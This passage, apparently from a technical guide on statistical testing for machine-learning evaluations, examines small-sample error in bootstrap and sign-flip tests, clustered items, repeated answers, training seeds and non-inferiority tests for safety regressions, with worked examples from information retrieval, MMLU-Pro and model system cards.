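This is good evidence against relying on a bootstrap interval for a small evaluation, but it probably overstates how well the Bayesian method performs, because the simulations drew true accuracies from the same distribution that the analysis used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal-curve ones.

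The simulations also provide little evidence about failure rates near 1%, because a uniform distribution puts only 2% of its weight on accuracies below 1% or above 99%. For a safety evaluation of a mature model, a uniform prior is hard to defend as a description of the developer's beliefs, since it assigns a 90% probability to a failure rate above 10%. The data largely override this prior when there are no failures in 500 prompts, but with no failures in 20 prompts the upper end of the interval is about 16%, and a developer with good evidence from earlier versions could justify a lower figure.

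## Small samples and the problem of scale

With a small test set, the shift test centres its resampled differences correctly but doesn't spread them widely enough. The observed difference then looks more unusual than it is, and the test rejects a true null hypothesis too often. This happens even when the item differences are symmetric, so it is a separate problem from skewness.

### Two errors in the spread

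Each draw in a resample picks one of the n observed item differences with equal probability. The variance of a single draw is therefore the average squared distance of those differences from d:

σ̂² = Σ (D_i − d)² / n

The average of n draws has variance σ̂²/n. The usual standard error, s/√n, divides the same sum by n − 1:

s² = Σ (D_i − d)² / (n − 1)

The smaller divisor is needed because observed values lie closer to their own average than to the population average. The resampled averages therefore have only (n − 1)/n times the usual variance. Hesterberg calls this shortfall narrowness bias.

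The shift test's second error is to treat the estimated spread, s, as exact. With 25 normally distributed differences, s is typically about 14% too high or too low. When s is too small, an unremarkable difference can look significant, and this adds more false positives than an overestimated s prevents. Student's t-test allows for this uncertainty by comparing the ratio t = d / (s/√n) with a distribution that has heavier tails than the normal curve.

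With 25 items, the resampled averages follow a roughly normal curve whose standard deviation is √(24/25) times the usual standard error. A two-sided shift test at the 5% level therefore rejects when |t| exceeds 1.96 × √(24/25) = 1.92, while the correct cutoff is 2.06. If the null hypothesis is true, the test rejects about 6.7% of the time. Of the extra 1.7 percentage points, about 1.2 come from ignoring the uncertainty in s and 0.5 from narrowness bias.

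The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Items | Shift test rejects when t is beyond | Correct cutoff | Type I error rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.78 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.26 | 9.6% |
| 25 | 1.92 | 2.06 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 1.94 | 2.01 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 5.4% |

The figures for the smallest samples are rough because averages of five resampled values don't follow a normal curve closely. The below-zero count uses the same resamples, so it has the same problem.

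On the 200 items of the running example, the effect would be only about 0.2 percentage points, but it is proportionally larger at stricter significance levels. With 25 items, for example, a test at the 1% level has a Type I error rate of about 1.9%.

Hesterberg says that the common view of the bootstrap as a method for small samples, and of classical formulas as methods for large ones, is backward.

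When the analyst resamples separately within categories, narrowness bias depends on the size of each category, so it can also be severe in a large data set if the categories are small. Hesterberg came across a British government survey with two people in each category, for which the bootstrap standard error would have been 29% too small.

Drawing n − 1 items in each resample instead of n removes the narrowness bias exactly, but a 5% test on 25 items would still have an error rate of about 6.2%. Hesterberg's "expanded" percentile interval corrects for both the bias and the remaining error by using more extreme percentiles. It cuts off 1.6% of the resamples on each side with 20 items and 0.9% with 10, instead of the usual 2.5%.

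The sign-flip test largely avoids the problem. Flipping signs never changes the squares of the item differences, so the flipped averages have variance

Σ D_i² / n² = (σ̂² + d²) / n

The extra d² widens the distribution when the observed difference is large. With 25 normally distributed differences, the test rejects when t is beyond about 2.07, which is almost exactly the correct cutoff.

### The studentized test

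Hall and Wilson address the problem of scale in their second guideline, which is to resample the ratio (θ* − θ̂)/σ̂*, where σ̂* is the standard error calculated from the resample itself. Dividing every resampled difference by the standard error of the original data would accomplish nothing, since it would rescale all of them equally. For a comparison of two versions, the studentized test works as follows:

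1. Calculate d, its standard error SE, and the ratio t = d/SE.
2. Draw n items with replacement, keeping both versions' scores on each item together.
3. Calculate the difference d* and the standard error SE* from this resample.
4. Record t* = (d* − d)/SE*.
5. Repeat, say 10,000 times. The one-sided p-value is the share of t* values at or above t.

For a two-sided test, Hall and Wilson count the resamples in which t* is at least as far from zero as t. Konietschke and Pauly instead double the smaller of the two tail shares. The methods agree if the t* values are symmetric, but doubling is preferable if the values are skewed, because it measures the evidence in the direction of the observed difference.

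Dividing by SE* helps because it removes the unknown scale. Suppose the item differences in a test set have a spread 14% below the population's. The resampled differences d* − d will also be about 14% too narrow, and this error carries over to the p-value in the shift test. In the studentized test, SE* is too small by the same proportion, so the error cancels. If the item differences are normal, t is pivotal, meaning that its distribution doesn't depend on their true standard deviation. For other distributions, t becomes approximately pivotal as the sample grows.

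The t* values also vary more than they would under a normal curve, because SE* changes from one resample to the next. The studentized test therefore accounts for uncertainty in the standard error, which the shift test leaves out. Hesterberg found that the corresponding interval did extremely well on normal data, even with very small samples.

Hall and Wilson stress that the second guideline improves the accuracy of the significance level and has no direct effect on power, so it usually matters only in borderline cases. In their temperature example, the gap of 14.6°C was significant under both the shift and studentized tests. A gap of 8°C would have been significant under the shift test, whose critical value was 7.4°C, but not under a t-test, which required about 8.4°C.

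### When studentizing fails

The studentized test needs a reliable standard error in every resample. Hall and Wilson warn that one may not be available for ratios of averages or for correlations, and suggest that an analyst might then disregard the second guideline or use a corrected percentile method. The share of harmful answers among the prompts a model did not refuse is a ratio of averages.

For metrics without a simple standard error formula, such as F1 and BLEU, the analyst can estimate SE* by drawing a second set of resamples from each resample. But with 10,000 resamples and 100 second-level resamples from each, this means computing the metric about a million times.

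Rare failures cause a more serious problem. In the earlier example of five failures against none on 500 prompts, t is 2.25. The ratio t* reaches that value only in the 0.2% or so of resamples with at least 13 failures, so the studentized p-value is about 0.002, while the exact test gives 0.031. Resamples with many failures have large standard errors, which keeps t* small in the upper tail. This adjustment is wrong here because differences between yes/no scores are symmetric under the null hypothesis; it would be right if they were skewed. Another 0.7% of resamples have no failures, so SE* is zero and t* is undefined.

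Arawjo found that the studentized interval performed worst among several bootstrap intervals for yes/no scores. With 15 items, its 95% interval contained the true value 60% of the time, compared with 69% for the percentile interval and 96% for the Wilson interval. With 100 items, the figures were 88%, 91% and 95%.

Tests on graded scores can also be inaccurate when there are very few pairs. Konietschke and Pauly simulated studentized tests on 7 and 10 pairs. When the scores were normal, resampling the differences gave a Type I error rate close to 5%. When both members of each pair came from the same strongly skewed distribution, the rate was 6% to 7% with 7 pairs and 8% to 9% with 10. The differences were still symmetric, so skewed differences can't explain the excess. Konietschke and Pauly attribute it to a lack of variety in the resamples. The excess grew until there were about 15 pairs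 and had disappeared by about 30.

Swapping scores within pairs again kept the rate close to 5%. Konietschke and Pauly divided by the standard error here too, but with sign flips that doesn't change the p-value. The sum of squared differences is the same for every pattern of signs, so the patterns with the largest averages also have the largest ratios.

### Evidence from search engines

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have examined these tests in more detail than anyone else who evaluates software. Their test sets are usually small, typically 50 topics. Each topic is a search request with documents that people have judged for relevance.

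Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, compared tests on 18,820 pairs of systems from TREC, a series of retrieval competitions, using 100,000 resamples or sign patterns for each pair. Among pairs for which at least one test gave a p-value of 0.0001 or more, the root mean square difference between p-values was 0.007 for the shift test and the t-test, and 0.011 for the shift test and the sign-flip test. They concluded that the choice among these three tests made no practical difference at 50 topics.

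They noticed that small p-values from the shift test were systematically lower than those from the other two tests, and wondered whether their implementation was the cause. In their worked example, the two-sided p-values were 0.0153 for the t-test, 0.0138 for the sign-flip test and 0.0107 for the shift test. The error in spread explains this pattern, since with 50 topics a t-test p-value of 0.0153 corresponds to a shift test p-value of about 0.011.

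In a follow-up, *Agreement Among Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2009) repeated the comparison on subsets of 10 to 40 topics. Among pairs with p-values between 0.0001 and 0.5, the typical gap between the shift test and t-test p-values rose from 0.008 with 50 topics to 0.041 with 10. The shift test's p-values were again lower. This also fits the calculation, which predicts that a t-test p-value of 0.05 on 10 topics becomes about 0.017 under the shift test.

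Neither study measured error rates. *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* objects to judging tests by their agreement with the permutation test, because agreement does not show how often either test is wrong.

*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* measured error rates on data simulated from statistical models fitted to the scores of real TREC systems. Each model described the score distributions of two systems and how their scores on a topic were related. To impose the null hypothesis, the researchers gave both systems the same score distribution, then simulated scores on 25, 50 or 100 new topics. They did this about 1.7 million times for each combination of metric and number of topics, using five metrics. Together with a similar set of simulations in which the systems differed, this produced more than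 500 million p-values.

At 50 topics, the Type I error rates of the t-test and the sign-flip test matched the nominal levels of 5% and 1%. The shift test's rates were 5.9% for a two-sided test at the 5% level, 5.4% for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 1.4% at the 1% level. The calculation for 50 normal differences gives 5.8%, 5.5% and 1.4%, so the error in spread explains nearly all of the excess. The bias shrank as the number of topics grew.

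The shift test was also the most powerful test in nearly every setting, especially with few topics. A test that rejects the null hypothesis too easily would be expected to show this pattern, and the study recommends that researchers stop using it. Even an accurate test can mislead when the test set is small. When the true difference in average precision was 0.01, the t-test on 50 topics gave a significant result in 9.5% of simulations, and about 7% of those results favoured the worse system.

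These simulations tested the sign-flip test under favourable conditions, because giving both systems the same score distribution tends to make the topic differences symmetric, as the test requires. Real differences are often skewed. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, measured skewness in 53,703 pairs of TREC systems at 50 topics and found a median absolute skewness of about 0.5, with about one pair in ten above 1.5.

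Urbano then simulated skewed differences with a true mean of zero. For one asymmetric distribution, the t-test's Type I error rate was 8.4% with 5 topics, 5.6% with 50 and 5.2% with 500. Under extreme skewness, it reached about 10% with 50 topics. The error rate of the Wilcoxon test, which replaces the differences with their ranks, rose from 11.7% with 50 topics to 63% with 500. Urbano notes that nobody has yet analyzed the bootstrap and permutation tests this way.

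Other simulations have given different results for the t-test and the Wilcoxon test, but not for the shift test. *Statistical Inference* (2021), a review of testing practice for recommendation systems, reports that the study based on score distributions found the expected false positive rates for the Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests but not for the t-test or the bootstrap. The results may differ partly because that study simulated new results for the same topics, while *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* simulated new topics for the same systems. Simulating new topics is closer to testing whether a difference would hold on further items. Both kinds of simulation support the sign-flip test over the shift test for small samples.

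### A handful of training runs

Samples are smallest when the unit is a training run. To find out whether a change in training method helps, developers may train each variant several times with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Each seed used for both variants gives one paired difference, no matter how many test items they score the models on.

With k pairs, there are 2^k patterns of sign flips. The most extreme result, in which every difference has the same sign, is matched only by its mirror image. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

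2 / 2^k = 2^(1 − k)

The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25 with three pairs, 0.125 with four, 0.0625 with five and 0.031 with six. A two-sided test therefore needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level, however large the differences are, and a one-sided test needs at least five.

Because so few p-values are possible, the test is also conservative. With six pairs, its actual Type I error rate at the 5% level is at most 3.1%. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports the same effect, for the same reason, in a permutation test of language models' answers to survey questions. That test was mildly conservative with five variations of the prompt and a small sample, but the effect disappeared as the number of variations grew.

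Bootstrap tests have the opposite problem and reject too often. If all three differences are positive, every resample has a positive average, so the number of resampled averages below zero is 0. Three independent differences from a distribution symmetric around zero all have the same sign 25% of the time, so a two-sided test based on this count has a Type I error rate of at least 25%. Studentizing doesn't solve this, because one in nine resamples of three different values contains the same value three times and has a standard error of zero.

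*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a study of reinforcement learning, measured the bootstrap test's false positive rate at different sample sizes and advised against using the test with fewer than 20 runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that an unpaired permutation test also had high false positive rates with fewer than five runs, even though both groups came from the same distribution. An exact permutation test cannot have this problem, so the likely cause is a p-value calculation that left out the observed arrangement or any arrangements tied with it. Leaving these out changes the p-value substantially when there are only a few possible arrangements.

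*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a deliberately strict rule for small numbers of runs. The developer trains both variants on the same seeds and uses the paired differences to calculate a two-sided sign-flip p-value and a 95% BCa interval, a bootstrap interval that adjusts its percentiles to correct for bias and skewness. The developer may claim an improvement only if the whole interval is above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

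Du tried the rule with three seeds on two image-classification tasks and one text-classification task. Six of the comparisons involved a real change to the training method, with average gains of 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The BCa interval was above zero in five of the six, but the sign-flip p-values were all about 0.25 or higher, so the rule never allowed a claim.

With three seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, so the rule that Du presents as a guard against exaggerated claims would have rejected even a gain of 50 points. Its power is zero whatever the true difference, so the experiment can't show how well the rule separates real gains from chance. The comparisons intended to check for false positives can't show this either, because they used identical models trained on identical seeds, which made every difference exactly zero.

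The sign-flip condition guards against false claims of improvement. A BCa interval can't extend beyond the smallest and largest observed differences, so it is above zero whenever all three differences are positive. If the variants were equally good and the differences symmetric, that would happen one time in eight, so a rule based on the interval alone would falsely claim an improvement at least that often.

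Five seeds are too few for a two-sided p-value below 0.05, although Du suggests that the rule has reasonable power with five or more. With six seeds, the rule allows a claim only when all six differences are positive, and the BCa condition adds nothing because the interval is then always above zero. Suppose the true gain is as large as the standard deviation of the differences between seeds, and the differences are normal. Each difference then has an 84% chance of being positive, and all six are positive only 35% of the time. A paired t-test on the same six runs would detect the gain about half the time.

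The t-test can give small p-values with few runs because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed. Hesterberg suggests that making such an assumption may be better than bootstrapping for the smallest samples. In Du's text-classification task, the larger change gave an average gain of 1.03 points, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20. The three differences appear to have been 0.76, 1.13 and 1.20, for which a paired t-test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. Three runs can't show whether the normal assumption is reasonable, so the credibility of that result depends on the developer's experience with similar training runs.

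More runs reduce the dependence on assumptions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, treats seeds as the units and calculates exact sign-flip p-values, with up to 32 seeds per comparison. It also corrects for multiple comparisons. In a group of 15, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/15, or about 0.0033, which a two-sided sign-flip test can't reach with fewer than ten pairs.

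## Choosing what to resample: items, groups and repeated runs

Every test described so far draws or flips items one at a time, which assumes that the items are independent. In many evaluations they are not. Ten questions may concern one passage, or a safety test may contain fifty rewordings of one harmful request. If an update makes a model misread the passage, the model will probably get several of the ten questions wrong, so those questions provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones would. Imposing the null hypothesis doesn't correct this, because it moves only the centre of the resampled distribution, while the spread still depends on what the analyst resamples.

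### The design effect

A cluster is a group of items whose scores are related. If a cluster has m items and any two of its item differences have correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is

Var(D₁ + … + D_m) = m Var(D) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent items would give m Var(D). Clustering therefore multiplies the variance of d by the factor in brackets, which statisticians call the design effect.

With clusters of 10 items and a correlation of 0.2 within clusters, the design effect is 2.8, so a standard error that ignores the clusters is too small by a factor of √2.8 = 1.67. A test that rejects at 1.96 of these standard errors is rejecting at 1.17 true standard errors, and it rejects a true null hypothesis 24% of the time. The shift test, the below-zero count and the sign-flip test all have roughly this error rate if they treat the items separately. Even the exact McNemar test no longer guarantees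 its nominal error rate, because it treats each item as an independent coin toss. Adding questions to each passage raises the error rate, and adding passages with the same number of questions does not lower it.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, simulated regressions with ten groups of observations. A test that ignored the groups rejected a true null hypothesis 11% of the time when each group had 2 observations, 27% with 10 and 68% with 100. The formula predicts 8%, 28% and 70%. In a regression, ρ is the correlation of the errors multiplied by that of the explanatory variable, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

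A paired test is affected by how strongly the item differences, rather than the scores, correlate within a passage. This correlation is usually much lower than that of the scores, because pairing removes most of the difficulty that a passage poses for both versions. The remaining correlation arises because the difference between versions varies from passage to passage.

### Resampling or flipping whole clusters

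The shift test needs only one change to work with clusters. After subtracting d from every item difference, the analyst draws whole clusters with replacement, as many as the test set has, and keeps every item in each one. The below-zero count also resamples whole clusters, but without subtracting d. Zhu (2020), in *On the Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing*, proposes cluster resampling for cases such as translated sentences from one article.

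For the sign-flip test, the analyst tosses one coin per cluster and, if it lands heads, swaps the two versions' scores on every item in that cluster. Items within a cluster can then be related in any way, but the clusters must be independent of one another, and each cluster's set of differences must be as likely as the same set with every sign reversed.

Suppose the running example's 200 items are 25 questions on each of eight passages. The new version's net wins on the passages are 7, 4, 3, 2, −1, −1, −1 and −1, which add up to the same 12 as before. The one-sided p-values are:

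| Test | Resampling items | Resampling passages |
|---|---|---|
| Below-zero count | 0.026 | 0.076 |
| Shift test | 0.027 | 0.084 |
| Sign-flip test | 0.033 | 0.129 |

The within-passage correlation is only about 0.04, but with 25 questions per passage it raises the standard error from 0.030 to 0.043. The two bootstrap p-values are probably too small, because eight passages are very few for a bootstrap. A t-test on the eight passage totals gives a p-value of 0.10.

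### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap extends the wild bootstrap, the econometric relative of the sign-flip test, to clusters. MacKinnon describes the key step as multiplying all of a cluster's residuals, or fitted errors, by the same random number, which preserves the relationships within the cluster. For a comparison of two versions, the residuals come from the same constant-plus-error model as before. The procedure has two forms:

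- The restricted form imposes the null hypothesis. The residuals are the item differences themselves. The analyst flips them by cluster and computes d*/SE*, using a standard error that allows for clustering.
- The unrestricted form leaves the observed difference in. The residuals are D − d. The analyst flips them by cluster, adds d back and computes (d* − d)/SE*.

With clusters of equal size, the restricted form gives the same p-value as flipping whole clusters. In the passage example, that p-value is 0.129, compared with 0.094 for the unrestricted form. The restricted form's p-value can't reach zero, because the real data are always one of the possible patterns. This isn't true of the unrestricted form, whose p-value can be exactly zero with three or four clusters.

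Cameron and colleagues measured how often several tests rejected a true null hypothesis at the 5% level, using 1,000 simulated data sets with 30 observations in each group:

| Test | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups | 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups ignored | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Cluster-robust standard error, normal curve | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Whole groups resampled, studentized, null not imposed | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
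| Wild cluster bootstrap, null imposed | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The last two rows differ both in how they resample and in whether they impose the null hypothesis, so we can't attribute the gap between them to imposing the null hypothesis alone. The study has no simulations of the unrestricted wild bootstrap, but it includes a real example on health insurance with eight yearly clusters. In that example, the unrestricted form gave p = 0.070 and the restricted form gave similar results.

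Later work favours the restricted form. *From Replications to Revelations* (2024) leaves the unrestricted form out of its simulations because earlier studies had repeatedly found it worse, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied economists, recommends using the restricted form routinely. But the ranking may depend on the details. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) simulated 24 clusters of varying size and found that some modified unrestricted tests did much better than the standard unrestricted one.

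*Randomization Inference* notes that the only theory for a small, fixed number of clusters requires the explanatory variables to be distributed similarly across clusters, which is restrictive in economics. This requirement should matter much less when two versions are tested on the same items, because the constant-plus-error model has no explanatory variables. Unequal cluster sizes are a more likely problem. *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that large-sample methods tend to be unreliable when a few clusters are much bigger than the rest.

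Clusters that are too small can leave most of the error in place. In another of Cameron and colleagues' simulations, based on wage data from six US states, a test that treated each state in each year as a separate cluster rejected a true null hypothesis 44% of the time. Treating each state as one cluster reduced this to 15%, and adding the wild bootstrap reduced it to 8%. The same problem arises when questions are nested in passages and passages in subjects.

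An analyst can check whether to resample items or whole subjects with a placebo test, which *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes for regressions. For an evaluation, the analyst would repeatedly split the subjects into two random halves and test whether the halves have the same average item difference. If an item-level test at the 5% level rejects much more often than 5% of the time, items within a subject aren't independent.

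### Fourteen subjects on MMLU-Pro

Kotawala applied the design effect to MMLU-Pro, which is a harder successor to MMLU and has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. He compared adjacent models in the top ten of a public leaderboard of open models, which gives nine pairs. He called a pair unresolved if the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved when he treated questions as independent, and six were unresolved when he treated subjects as clusters.

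The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001, but subjects average 859 questions, so even that gives a design effect of about 1.9. Two pairs changed status:

| Models ranked | Gap (points) | Correlation | Design effect | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th and 5th | 6.6 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5th and 6th | 1.9 | 0.007 | 6.7 | 5,787 | 39,009 |

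A gap can be unresolved and still be significant. The gap between the fourth and fifth models is 14.6 standard errors if the questions are independent and 2.6 after dividing by the square root of the design effect, which is still above the t-test cutoff of 2.16 for 14 clusters. The gap between the fifth and sixth falls from 4.0 standard errors to 1.6, which is not significant. Across all nine pairs, this adjustment reduces the number of significant gaps from six to four.

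Fourteen clusters are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. When Kotawala resampled the subjects, six pairs were unresolved in 55% of resamples and five in 45%. Most of this variation comes from the pair of models ranked fourth and fifth, because the number of questions needed to resolve it ranged from about 7,500 to 17,700. These resamples held the gaps between models fixed, so the full uncertainty is larger. Leaving out health, law or psychology also reduced the number of unresolved pairs to five.

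The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how the analyst defines a cluster. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, and grouping the questions into four difficulty levels left all nine unresolved. The difficulty result deserves less weight because there were only four groups and Kotawala measured difficulty by the accuracy of the same ten models. As expected, random clusters left four pairs unresolved, the same number as treating the questions as independent. Kotawala presents the analysis as a sensitivity check and does not claim that six is the correct count.

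Whether to treat subjects as clusters depends on the claim being tested. Resampling subjects treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger set, so it suits a claim that one model is better at academic questions in general. If the claim concerns these 14 subjects in these proportions, the analyst should keep every subject in every resample and draw questions within each. This treats variation in the gap across subjects, such as a large gap in law and none in physics, as a fact about the models rather than as noise. Passages in a reading test should be resampled as clusters, because the particular passages are rarely of interest in themselves.

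### Repeated answers to one prompt

A developer who samples five answers per prompt from each version has five times as many scores, but no more prompts. The five answers form a cluster. Wang's split between data noise and prediction noise gives the correlation within it. Let V_data be the variance across prompts of the expected gap between the versions, and V_pred the variance that comes from sampling the answers. Then

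ρ = V_data / (V_data + V_pred)

and with K answers per prompt and n prompts,

SE(d) = √((V_data + V_pred / K) / n)

For pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang found that data noise typically contributed less than half as much standard error as prediction noise. This implies that ρ is below 0.2 and that the design effect for five answers per problem is below 1.8. Treating the 2,500 pairs of answers as independent could therefore give a test at the 5% level a Type I error rate of up to about 14%.

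The remedy is to average each version's answers within a prompt and run any of the tests on the n averages, which also increases power. With the MATH500 figures, five answers per prompt would cut the standard error by at least 40% compared with one. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, averaging over many answers reduces the smallest significant difference between typical models from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. The benefit is smaller when the models sample at a low temperature, because their answers vary less and prediction noise is a smaller part of the total noise.

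Some analysts resample in two stages, drawing prompts and then drawing answers within each prompt. For an average score, this counts the prediction noise twice, because the prompt averages already include some noise from the sampled answers. With five answers per prompt and V_pred four times V_data, the standard error is about 16% too large. Resampling answers while keeping every prompt is appropriate only for a claim about these exact prompts, and with two answers per prompt it underestimates the variance by half.

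A sign-flip test that swaps all of a prompt's answers together tests for a difference across the population of prompts, whereas shuffling individual answers between the versions tests whether they behave identically on each prompt. The shuffling test can reject its null hypothesis even when the average hasn't changed, because an update may help on some prompts and hurt equally on others.

With enough answers per prompt, very small differences become significant. In Wang's example, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and another has a 61% chance. Enough sampling will show that the second is better, although both would score 100% if each gave its most common answer. The analyst still has to decide whether a one-point gap matters.

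### Training seeds and the Multi-Bootstrap

To test whether one finished model is better than another, for example before a release, the analyst can treat both models as fixed and resample items. A claim that a new training method is better than an old one is broader, because repeating the training with a different seed would produce a different model. Resampling cannot estimate this variation between training runs when there is only one model from each method.

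A training seed also differs from a sampled answer in that it affects every item at once. Wang notes that formulas for prediction noise assume independent randomness on each question, which holds for sampled answers but not for training seeds. Adding items therefore can't average out the effect of a seed. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, one question-answering benchmark produced significant differences more often than chance would explain, while HellaSwag produced them less often. Two models trained from different seeds can truly differ, so the excess doesn't mean the test is faulty.

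Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. They also proposed a test for such data, the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. Draw seeds with replacement.
2. Separately, draw items with replacement.
3. Average each method's scores over all combinations of the drawn seeds and items, and take the difference.
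4. Repeat. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the difference is negative.

If both methods start from the same 25 models, the analyst draws one set of seeds and uses it for both. Otherwise, the analyst draws seeds separately for each method but still uses the same items for both. The p-value comes from counting the resampled differences below zero, so the resamples keep the observed difference.

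Sellam and colleagues used the test to study gender bias, measured as a correlation across 60 occupations. They compared two ways of training on text with swapped pronouns: from scratch, or as a short addition to ordinary training. Training from scratch gave a bias score 0.064 lower. The p-value depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | P-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
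| Both | 0.132 |

An analyst who resampled only the seeds would have reported strong evidence of an improvement. That result would be valid for these 60 occupations, but the evidence for the claim about bias in general is much weaker.

The Multi-Bootstrap is somewhat conservative. Noise specific to one combination of seed and item enters through both draws, and the procedure counts it about three times. *Cluster-Robust Inference* gives a variance formula for data with two overlapping kinds of cluster, which avoids this overcounting. The formula adds the variance from clustering by seed to the variance from clustering by item, then subtracts the variance from clustering by their combinations. The difference is small when there are many seeds and items, but it may have contributed to the p-value of 0.132. If the two sources of error in the table added up, the p-value would be about 0.09.

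Prompt wording also adds noise. Wang points to several 2026 studies that measure noise from prompt wording or automated judges separately from sampling noise. The right way to resample wordings depends on how the developer varied them. A paraphrase written for one item affects only that item, so the analyst can average over paraphrases as over repeated answers. A template applied to the whole test set affects every item at once, as a training seed does. If a claim should hold for other templates, the analyst must resample templates and items together.

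## Testing for a regression and comparing many versions

The tests so far check whether the data rule out a true difference of zero. Before releasing an update, a developer often needs to know whether the data rule out a serious drop in score. A non-significant result doesn't rule one out, because a test with too few prompts will miss even a large drop.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports two drops from the previous version in the share of safe responses that "have low statistical significance." The share fell from 85.2% to 78.1% on graphic violence and from 96.5% to 92.6% on violent illicit behaviour, where the share of unsafe responses more than doubled. If "low statistical significance" means that the 95% interval for each drop includes zero, and the intervals are roughly symmetric around the observed drops, then they also include true drops about twice as large, of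 14 points and nearly 8 points.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a regression on hateful image prompts was not statistically significant, and that the model performed "on par with or better than" its predecessor across all safety evaluations. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's behaviour in long conversations as "in line with" Opus 4.8. These claims can be tested only if the developer states how large a loss would still count as "on par" or "in line".

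Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports harmless response rates of 98.76% ± 0.29% for Opus 4.1 and 97.27% ± 0.43% for Opus 4. The gap is wide enough that these separate margins of error suffice to compare the two versions. For closer scores, separate margins are a poor guide because they don't account for the pairing between the versions' scores.

### The non-inferiority test

In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is instead that the update raises the true failure rate by at least a margin M, which the developer sets at the smallest unacceptable rise. Rejecting this hypothesis supports the claim that any rise is smaller than M. A Type I error now means accepting an update that is too unsafe, and a shortage of data makes it harder for the update to pass rather than easier.

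The resampled distribution has to centre on M. If a failure scores 1, so that a positive difference means more failures, the shift test becomes:

1. Subtract d from every item difference and add M.
2. Draw n of these values with replacement and take their average.
3. Repeat, say 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of averages at or below d.

An analyst can get the same p-value from ordinary resamples by counting those with d* − d + M ≤ d, or

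d* ≤ 2d − M

Sellam and colleagues likewise recommend testing against any threshold fixed in advance.

The counterpart of the below-zero count keeps the observed difference in the resampled data and calculates the share of resamples with d* at or above M. Both tests are equivalent to checking whether the upper end of a 90% interval is below M, since the interval leaves 5% on each side. This is the percentile interval for the count and the basic interval for the shift test.

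Suppose a developer runs 1,000 safety prompts. The old version fails on 20, the new one on 24, and both fail on 10 of the same prompts. Only the new version fails on 14 prompts, and only the old one fails on 10, so the difference in failure rates is d = 0.004, with a standard error of 0.0049. The margin is 1 percentage point.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Has the failure rate risen at all? (exact McNemar test, one-sided) | p = 0.27 |
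| Is the rise below 1 point? (shift test, d* ≤ −0.002) | p = 0.13 |
| Is the rise below 1 point? (share of resamples with d* ≥ 0.01) | p = 0.13 |
| Upper end of the 90% interval | 1.2 points |

The rise of 0.4 points is neither significant nor shown to be below the margin. A two-sided test for a difference would miss a true rise of a full point about half the time with these prompts, so its silence means little. The number of prompts needed for 80% power in the non-inferiority test is

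n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × s / (M − δ)²

where s is the share of discordant items and δ is the true rise. With s = 0.024, the developer would need about 1,500 prompts if the versions were equally safe and about 4,100 if the true rise were 0.4 points.

Sign flips don't work unchanged here, because swapping the two versions' scores always produces a distribution centred on zero. The analyst can subtract M from every item difference before flipping, but the null hypothesis then requires the differences to be symmetric around M. Yes/no scores can't meet this requirement, because a difference of 0 would have to be as likely as one of 0.02, which never occurs. The test is therefore no longer exact, but it is still a fair approximation when there are many discordant items. It gives p ≈ 0.12 in the example.

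Centring on M also leaves the spread unchanged, which can be dangerous when failures are rare. If neither version fails on any prompt, every shifted average equals M exactly and the p-value is 0, so an update would pass the shift test after even one prompt. The exact limits for rare failures avoid this, as does simulating from a fitted model in which the failure rate has risen by M. In the example, that model has the new version failing alone on 1.8% of prompts and the old one failing alone on 0.8%, and gives p = 0.14.

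### Degradation after quantization

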